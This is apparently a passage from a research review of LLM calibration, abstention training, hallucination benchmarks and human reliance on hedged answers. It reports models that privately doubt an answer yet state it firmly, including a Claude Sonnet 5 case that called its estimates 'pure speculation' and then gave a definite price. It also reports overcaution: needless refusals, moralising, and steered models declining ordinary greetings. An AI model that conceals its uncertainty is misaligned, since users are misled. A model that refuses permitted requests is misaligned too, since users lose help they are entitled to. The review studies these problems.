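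Forecasters often use a logarithmic penalty, which also encourages honest confidence but has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give an answer certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and score zero.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each came with eight paragraphs. Answering a question required two relevant paragraphs, but the researchers removed one from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with the averages on six other sets of questions, which cover trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The separate classifier is a second model that they trained to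 predict whether an answer was right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus separate classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

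On HotpotQA, the confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. It did less to help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness only. A model that stated 62.1% confidence in every answer, matching its accuracy, would have had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.235. The model could therefore have achieved most of this improvement by lowering its confidence across the board, without learning which answers were wrong.

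A second experiment, on mathematics problems, gave a similar result. The confidence reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.9% without it. Damani and colleagues also tried adding a short supervised stage first, training the model to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other kinds of questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

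The trained model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this analysis improves calibration less than the reward does. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

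### A reward for right, declined and wrong answers

When a model states its confidence, someone else must decide whether the answer is good enough to use. A model can also learn to make that decision itself. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

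Their algorithm samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average is −0.375, so "I don't know", which scores 0, becomes more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.375, and "I don't know" becomes less likely. If "I don't know" also scored −1, the algorithm would treat it like a wrong answer.

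Llama 3.1 8B was trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and could read retrieved documents. R-Tuning was adapted by sampling 256 answers to each training question and changing the label to "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. The table gives the share of each kind of response on the test questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
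| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with the three-way reward instead of the reward for right answers only led to about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The loss of right answers was larger on difficult questions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several steps, the three-way reward halved right answers without retrieved documents, from 16.4% to 8.2%, and reduced wrong ones from 83.6% to 16.0%. A user who wanted to avoid errors might still prefer the more cautious model.

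A developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for "I don't know". With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the model should answer only when it is more than 25%, 50% and 75% likely to be right, respectively. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, the model declined 15%, 24% and 34% of questions at these settings, so it became more cautious as the reward rose, as intended. They conclude that a reward of zero is best, but their main score also gives zero points for declining, which favors that setting. If the score gave half a point for declining, the reward of 0.5 would score higher than zero, 51.6 to 49.2.

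They also tried adding a bonus for answering "I don't know" to questions that the original model had failed 256 times, but this lowered the score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the bonus's labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training. Supervised examples have the same weakness.

Fixed labels can still work if the model's abilities stay stable. Yang and colleagues used them in reinforcement learning, giving the model 1 point when its decision to solve or delegate matched the label and −1 when it did not. In eight tests on mathematics and programming, 4.5% of the labels changed after training, less than the 5.4% expected from random variation between samples. The method gave the most accurate decisions in most comparisons, but for Qwen3-14B on science questions it scored 0.57, below the 0.61 from supervised training on the model's own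 explanations.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether acting on these decisions was useful. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of a set of mathematics problems correctly, and a much larger model answered 86%. When Qwen3-4B chose which problems to pass to the larger model, the pair answered 80% correctly, compared with 72% when the same number of problems were passed at random.

### How reasoning training can weaken refusals

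Training that rewards only right answers can make a model less willing to admit that a question has no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this on four open models trained with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make solvable problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

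In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 and 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version omits the starting number. After ordinary reasoning training, a model assumed, with no support from the question, that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The models refused few unanswerable questions before this training and even fewer after it. On one set of unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. Rewarding only correct answers encourages this behavior. In a related problem, the calibration error of Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on new kinds of questions.

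Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the same test rose from 8% to 85%. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. The smallest model barely learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

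The repair covers only questions that have no answer, since a refusal earns a point only on those. If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, "I don't know" still earns nothing, so guessing remains the better strategy. The training teaches a model to notice missing information in a question, which is different from noticing gaps in its own knowledge. The training data also contains mistakes. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems did not meet their criteria.

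### Whether the training carries over to new questions

A general chatbot will receive many kinds of questions that its training did not cover. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that discrimination can carry over to such questions better than calibration. After training on HotpotQA, the model's AUROC was nearly the same on six other datasets (0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69), but its calibration error was seven times as high on the other datasets, at 0.21. A developer could adjust the model's stated percentages, though each kind of question might need its own correction.

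How well the training carries over to other kinds of questions also depends on the training questions. After training on mathematics, the AUROC was lower on other kinds of questions than on mathematics (0.60 versus 0.67), and the calibration error was higher (0.25 versus 0.10).

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected without an answer key. Suppose a model answers the same question twice, giving one name with 70% confidence and a different name with 60%. If only one name can be right, the two confidences should total at most 100%, but here they total 130%. Damani and colleagues found that such totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets.

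Training to abstain on one set of factual questions carried over well to others. Wei and colleagues trained Llama only on CRAG, but when given retrieved documents, it also gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones on three other sets. On Google queries, for example, its share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 25%. On grade-school mathematics, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and the model declined only 2.7% of the problems.

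After R-Tuning, the model declined 91.3% of the problems on the same mathematics test and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before training. It had not learned to decline only the problems it couldn't solve. The "I don't know" labels explain only part of the drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also cut the share solved, to 16.3%.

The decisions that Yang and colleagues trained models to make transferred unevenly between mathematics and science. On science questions, Qwen3-4B had a macro F1 of 0.42 without this training, 0.51 after training on mathematics and 0.64 after training on science. On mathematics problems, training on science worked almost as well as training on mathematics, with scores of 0.78 and 0.80.

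They also gave 722 programming problems to models trained on mathematics or science. Before this training, the models attempted every problem. Afterwards they attempted 83% to 92%, but a single attempt succeeded on only 57% to 68%, so they were still overconfident.

The models had learned something about their own abilities, beyond which programming problems are hard in general. Yang and colleagues compared each model's decisions with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model. After they controlled for the unrelated model's success, the decisions still correlated with the model's own success at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the model's own success instead, the decisions correlated with the unrelated model's success at no more than 0.09.

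Shi and colleagues make the most striking claim that this training carries over from one subject to another. After training with unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary reasoning training. They interpret this as the model being aware of the limits of its knowledge. But all of their answerable test questions were about mathematics, so they did not test whether the model had also started to refuse factual questions it could answer. Testing that would require mixing answerable and unanswerable factual questions, then counting how often the model refuses the first kind and answers the second.

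## When a model should decline to answer

We need to know which questions a model should decline before we can judge whether it declines too often or too rarely. A question can lack a good direct answer for several reasons, and "I don't know" is the best reply in only some of these cases.

### Reasons to decline and what to do instead

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes six situations in which a model should not answer directly. It leaves out a seventh, in which the answer exists but the model can't reliably give it. The table gives an example of each situation and a reply that usually suits it.

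| Reason | Example | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | The birth year of an obscure chemist | Look it up, or give a coarser answer such as "in the 1850s" |
| Nobody knows | The name of the first person to reach Australia | Explain that it is unknown |
| The premise is false | The year of Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize | Correct the premise (she won two) |
| A necessary detail is missing | A drug dose that depends on an unstated weight | Ask for the detail |
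| The user's meaning is unclear | What "PGGB" stands for, with no field named | Ask, or state an assumption and answer |
| The fact may have changed | The Bank of Canada's policy rate | Look it up, or give the last known figure with its date |
| The answer depends on personal views | Whether to tell a friend a painful truth | Set out the considerations |

In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a user asks how much prednisone to give their dog, who is prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. "I don't know" would be true but unhelpful. The model could ask for the weight or explain the calculation, which gives 50 mg for a 10 kg dog. If the user adds that the dog has stopped eating, the model should refer them to a vet, who can examine the dog.

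Asking users what they mean is worth the delay when the possible answers differ and a wrong one would do harm. Otherwise it is often better to state an assumption and answer. If nine in ten people who ask about an abbreviation mean the same thing, the model can immediately reply, "In genomics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder". Anyone who meant something else can see from "In genomics" that the answer is about the wrong field.

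A coarser answer gives up precision for a better chance of being right. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 35% to 1853, 30% to 1856, 25% to 1858 and 10% to years in other decades. Its best single year is probably wrong, but "in the 1850s" has a 90% chance of being right. Tests don't always reward coarser answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. It grades "25" as partially correct, which earns no points, the same as declining to answer.

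Researchers also disagree about what counts as abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues include any reply that avoids a direct answer, even one that answers part of the question or adds caveats. The grading instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) also include replies that make assumptions, while very similar instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) do not. Jackson and colleagues count only replies that give no answer. "Assuming she weighs 10 kg, give her 50 mg" would therefore be an abstention in one study and an answer in another, so the studies' abstention rates are not comparable.

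### Coverage and error

The system can detect some of these problems from the question itself. But when the model lacks the fact, the system has to rely on a confidence score and decline to answer if the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but also coverage, the share of questions the system answers. The table shows this for 100 invented questions, which the system answers in order from most to least confident.

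| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Wrong share of answers | Right − wrong | Right − 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 5.0% | 18 | 16 |
| 40% | 37 | 3 | 7.5% | 34 | 28 |
| 60% | 53 | 7 | 11.7% | 46 | 32 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 20.0% | 48 | 16 |
| 100% | 69 | 31 | 31.0% | 38 | −24 |

Reducing coverage from 100% to 80% removes 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones, while reducing it from 40% to 20% removes 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones. The best coverage depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, as in the threshold rule. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, 80% coverage has the highest score. If it loses three times as many, 60% does.

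Declining to answer sacrifices fewer correct answers when the score is good at separating correct answers from wrong ones. If the score were no better than chance, about 31% of the answers given would be wrong no matter how many questions the system declined, so declining would only make it less useful. If the score separated them perfectly, the system could answer 69 questions without an error.

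The threshold can be higher if the system searches the web after declining, because a needless abstention then costs only a few seconds.

### Setting the threshold from past questions

A developer may want to limit errors, for instance to a wrong answer on at most 10% of questions. In the table, 60% coverage meets this limit, with 7 wrong answers to 100 questions. But the developer chose that threshold because it worked on those 100 questions, so it may do slightly worse on the next one. Conformal methods add a safety margin that turns the past results into a guarantee. The developer collects past questions with known answers and chooses the lowest threshold for which

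(wrong answers + 1) / (past questions + 1) ≤ limit

At 60% coverage, the left side is 8/101, or 7.9%, which is within the limit. At 80% it is 17/101, or 16.8%, which is too high. The developer should therefore choose 60% coverage from the five options in the table.

This works because the developer's threshold is at least as strict as a second one, the lowest threshold that produces at most 10 wrong answers on the 100 old questions and the new one combined. If the new question is the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 101, so the chance that the second threshold produces a wrong answer to it is at most 10/101, or 9.9%. The developer can't calculate the second threshold without knowing how the new question will turn out. But the formula allows at most 9 wrong answers to the old questions, so the developer's threshold produces at most 10 on all 101, even if the new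 answer is wrong. It therefore can't be lower than the second threshold, and the 9.9% limit applies to it too.

The assumption that the new question is the same kind as the old ones is called exchangeability. It requires that the questions were equally likely to have arrived in any order. A threshold set using trivia questions has no guarantee when users ask about tax law. The guarantee also no longer holds if the developer updates the model, or if events make some of the model's knowledge out of date.

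Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits wrong answers only as a share of all questions, including the declined ones. At 60% coverage, 7% of all questions get a wrong answer, but 11.7% of the answers are wrong. Limiting the second figure requires a different procedure, because raising the threshold can increase or decrease it. The guarantee also applies only to the average across subjects. If a tenth of the questions are legal, a system could answer 55% of those and 5% of the rest wrongly and still meet the 10% limit.

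Finally, the method does not improve the confidence score. With a score no better than chance, the system in the table would have to decline about 70% of questions to meet the limit, including about 70% of those it would have answered correctly. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal methods to language models in 2024, using the similarity of a model's repeated answers as the score. Their guarantee still holds when a model repeats the same errors, but the system may have to decline many more questions to meet it.

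### The AA-Omniscience leaderboard

AA-Omniscience, which Anthropic uses in its system cards, tests whether models decline when they lack a fact. The company Artificial Analysis released it in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each reply as right, partially right, wrong or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues define two main measures:

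net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly among all those it did not get right, including those it declined to answer. It is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

Published results from the launch fit these formulas. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives its hallucination rate as 48%. This means it gave wrong answers to 48% of the remaining 64%, or about 31% of all questions, and 36 minus 31 is a net score of about 5. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

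Models have improved a great deal since then. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

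Under these definitions, the difference between 79 and 67 means that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It did not give the right answer to 21% of the questions, so about 57% of those responses were wrong (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding). The most accurate model on the leaderboard therefore still gives a wrong answer more often than it declines or gives a partial answer. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had a similar profile. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination.

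The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented model that knows less but is more cautious.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Invented cautious model | 60% | 2% | 38% | 58 | 5% |

Fable 5.2 has the higher net score because the formula subtracts only one point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted two, the cautious model would lead by 56 to 55, and if it subtracted three, by 54 to 43. A student who plans to check every answer might prefer Fable 5.2, but a company that sends answers to customers unchecked might prefer the cautious model, which would make 20 errors per 1,000 questions instead of 120.

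A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model's answers are reliable. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but it was right on only 16% of the questions. It answered 26% of the other 84% wrongly, or about 22% of all questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, now has the third-lowest rate, 8%. The measure can also make a more knowledgeable model look worse. A model that is right on 40% of questions and wrong on 12% has a rate of 20%. That is lower than Fable 5.2's rate, although the model makes as many errors as Fable 5.2 and gives about half as many right answers.

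Kalai and colleagues wanted the main tests to reward abstention, and Artificial Analysis now partly does this. Its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. This gives Fable 5.2 about 10 points from AA-Omniscience, and would give the cautious model almost 11. A model that declined every question would get 5, about half as much as Fable 5.2, so the reward for declining is rather generous.

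### AbstentionBench and later tests

AbstentionBench covers the other six reasons to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly and others that it can answer. They made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model could get perfect recall by declining everything, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models' main fault was answering too often.

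Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. For example, average recall was nearly the same for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average. It dropped even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same on one set of problems and fell on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Two pairs of models alone would be weak evidence for a general effect of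 reasoning, but *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, by Song, Shi and Zhao, reports the same decline in four other models.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution without saying so in the reply. Anthropic reports a case from the training of Claude Sonnet 5. A user asked for the total price of three water heaters and wanted only the dollar figure, but the model had no access to the price lists. The model called its estimates "pure speculation" in its reasoning, then answered "$8,400.00". The requested format left no room for a warning, so the model should have broken it.

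A system prompt that described when to abstain improved recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. Developers can use such a prompt now, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves models' reasoning about uncertainty. Their absolute figures are out of date because they tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figures are also somewhat imprecise because the small model that judged the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

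*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. A model that declined every question would have perfect recall but a precision of only 44.7%. The paper also notes that AbstentionBench classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable. If a model declines an answerable question because it doesn't know the answer, AbstentionBench counts this as excess caution, whereas AA-Omniscience counts it as better than guessing.

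*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, and finds that a model's behavior on these reliably predicts its behavior on rare real ones. This is useful because researchers can invent any number of concepts, while rare facts are hard to collect and verify.

*EARS* (2026) objects that artificially altered questions may not resemble the ones people ask. The objection applies to the shortened mathematics problems in AbstentionBench, since few users would send only the last sentence of a problem. *EARS* also describes Abstain-R1, a training method that rewards a model for declining an underspecified request and for the clarification that follows. Assessing both is closer to what users need than recording only whether the model declined.

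### The cost of too much caution

A model that declines more often may also decline questions it should answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of activations linked to abstaining on factual questions and added it to the activations of several models. The models then declined 88% to 98% of subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions, up from between 0% and 44%. But they also declined 64% to 90% of ordinary conversation openers, up from 8% to 14%. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model replied that there was no prior conversation or context. Each set had only 50 prompts, but the effect is large. The pattern seems to represent a general tendency to withhold answers.

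Anthropic's results on AA-Omniscience show a more successful increase in caution. The table compares three Claude models using data from the Sonnet 5 system card (June 2026). The approximate figures for Sonnet 4.6 are calculated from its net score and error rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 49% | 35.0% | about 16% | about 42% |
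| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73.4% | 20.9% | 5.7% | 22% |

Sonnet 5 gave about 2 fewer right answers and 8.5 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Sonnet 4.6, a good trade for most purposes. Mythos 5 made fewer errors than Sonnet 5 while declining far fewer questions, because it could answer more of them correctly. The number of questions a model declines is therefore a poor measure of its reliability. Anthropic warns that problems in the second half of Sonnet 5's training may have affected its results.

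People who tried Sonnet 5 inside Anthropic before its release reported that it hedged too much on factual questions and when asked to extract information from a text. They also reported needless refusals and preachiness, particularly when its reasoning was switched off. In Anthropic's automated tests, however, it refused needlessly about as often as Sonnet 4.6, which does not fully match these reports.

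The same tests include a "wet blanket" score for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone, and Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on it than Sonnet 4.6. A model can score badly on it while answering every question. Anthropic suggests the result may be linked to Sonnet 5's lower sycophancy, since it was less inclined to praise users and their bad ideas. If so, training a model to disagree more often can also make it less pleasant when there is nothing to disagree with.

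Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the next model in the Mythos line, on the public AA-Omniscience questions for its September 2026 system card. (Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards.) Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error.

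The net score hardly changed, so the additional right and wrong answers roughly canceled out. If the two models have about the same knowledge, Mythos 5.1 was right about half the time on the extra questions it answered. At that rate, answering is no better or worse than declining if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Mythos 5 would be the better choice for a user whom a wrong answer harms more than a right answer helps.

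## How people respond to signs of uncertainty

A wrong answer usually does harm only when someone acts on it. Developers add hedges, percentages and source links to prevent this, but these work only if they change what people do.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance.

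Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 of them right, and she accepts 90% of both kinds. She ends up with 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A general warning might make her suspicious of everything, so that she accepts only 60% of both kinds, or 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Compared with no warning, she would avoid 6 errors but lose 24 right answers. A better signal might lead her to accept 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. She would then have 68 right answers and 8 wrong ones, avoiding 10 errors and losing only 4 right answers.

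Her trust falls in both cases, so a survey that found lower trust could not be used to distinguish them. The cases differ in the gap between the two acceptance rates, which is zero under the general warning and 45 percentage points with the better signal.

The harm from rejecting a right answer depends on what the user does next. She loses a minute if she looks it up, but if she has no other source, she may replace it with a worse guess.

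### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the linked sources and search the web.

In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong.

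| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, while the impersonal ones had no significant effect. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly, so this is only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

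The random hedges probably helped because participants could check the answers. They can't help someone who only reads the answer. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. A search tends to confirm a right answer and overturn a wrong one. A first-person hedge raised the share of people who answered correctly from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right.

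The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. In an exploratory comparison of cases where the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 43.6% of the group that saw first-person hedges still answered correctly, compared with 33.0% of the group that never saw a hedge.

The participants without AI answers were the most accurate, because the AI was wrong half the time. A chatbot that is usually right would compare better with having no AI. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, rating their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

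Small changes in wording can greatly affect how many people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured the share of people who would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase. It was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". A developer who swapped "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which look interchangeable, could change how many users accept an answer.

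### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence with the confidence its text inspires in readers. They recruited 301 people in the United States, who each read a model's responses to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The internal probabilities of the three models distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. So the explanations did not convey much of the information in the models' probabilities.

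In a second experiment, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each one expressed low, medium or high confidence, for example "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths, from a bare statement of about 9 words to an explanation of roughly 100. People were more confident when the wording was more confident, as they should be. But they were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement).

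Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed their existing ratings, keeping only those where a participant had happened to see the matching version, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low internal probability. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

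However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model, and across these experiments participants chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants in the medical experiment could search the web when they doubted an answer, but here, knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help participants find a better one.

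### The same hedge in different languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether people respond to hedges the same way in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each of their two languages, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

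Participants relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of a model's strongly worded replies that were wrong to estimate the risk of people relying on a wrong reply. For GPT-4o in English, 11.3% of strongly worded replies were wrong, which gives a risk of 7.5%. In Japanese the risk was 11.7%.

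Models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but this may not make Japanese speakers safer. When prompted to express confidence, GPT-4o used weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. Yet bilingual speakers were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less of a warning.

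The risk figures are rough. They combine error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, and are based on the assumption that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. They also leave out how often a model uses strong wording in each language.

Terranova and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked native speakers how confident an AI sounded. Japanese speakers rated strong expressions of confidence lower than speakers of most other languages did. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the weakest hedges than English speakers did. Each language had only seven to ten raters, and they rated how confident the AI sounded, not whether they would rely on it. A Japanese speaker could hear less confidence in a phrase and still be more willing to act on it.

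In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, people relied even more on plain statements than on strongly worded ones. Most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were plain statements, so unhedged errors are especially dangerous.

### Percentages and highlighted passages

A percentage is less ambiguous than a phrase such as "pretty sure", but the evidence on whether it improves decisions is mixed, and much of it comes from older systems. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which confidence figures improved performance on judging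 the tone of texts and answering questions.

People also pay attention to a system's track record. In a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, summarized by Poelitz and colleagues, users' acceptance depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the system's stated confidence. A chatbot that displays 90% confidence may therefore lose users' trust if they keep finding errors, but most users never learn which of its answers were wrong.

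Highlighting can show which part of an answer is doubtful. Researchers have tried it for computer code and AI search, and Kim and colleagues consider the results promising, especially when the underlying estimates are well calibrated. But when the detector is wrong, the highlights are wrong too, and even Obeso and colleagues' best probe would highlight some correct names and dates and miss some invented ones.

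### Explanations, links and visible contradictions

Users can check an answer by opening its source links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search elsewhere.

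| Theta's response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first two gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people more willing to accept both kinds of answer. Links alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

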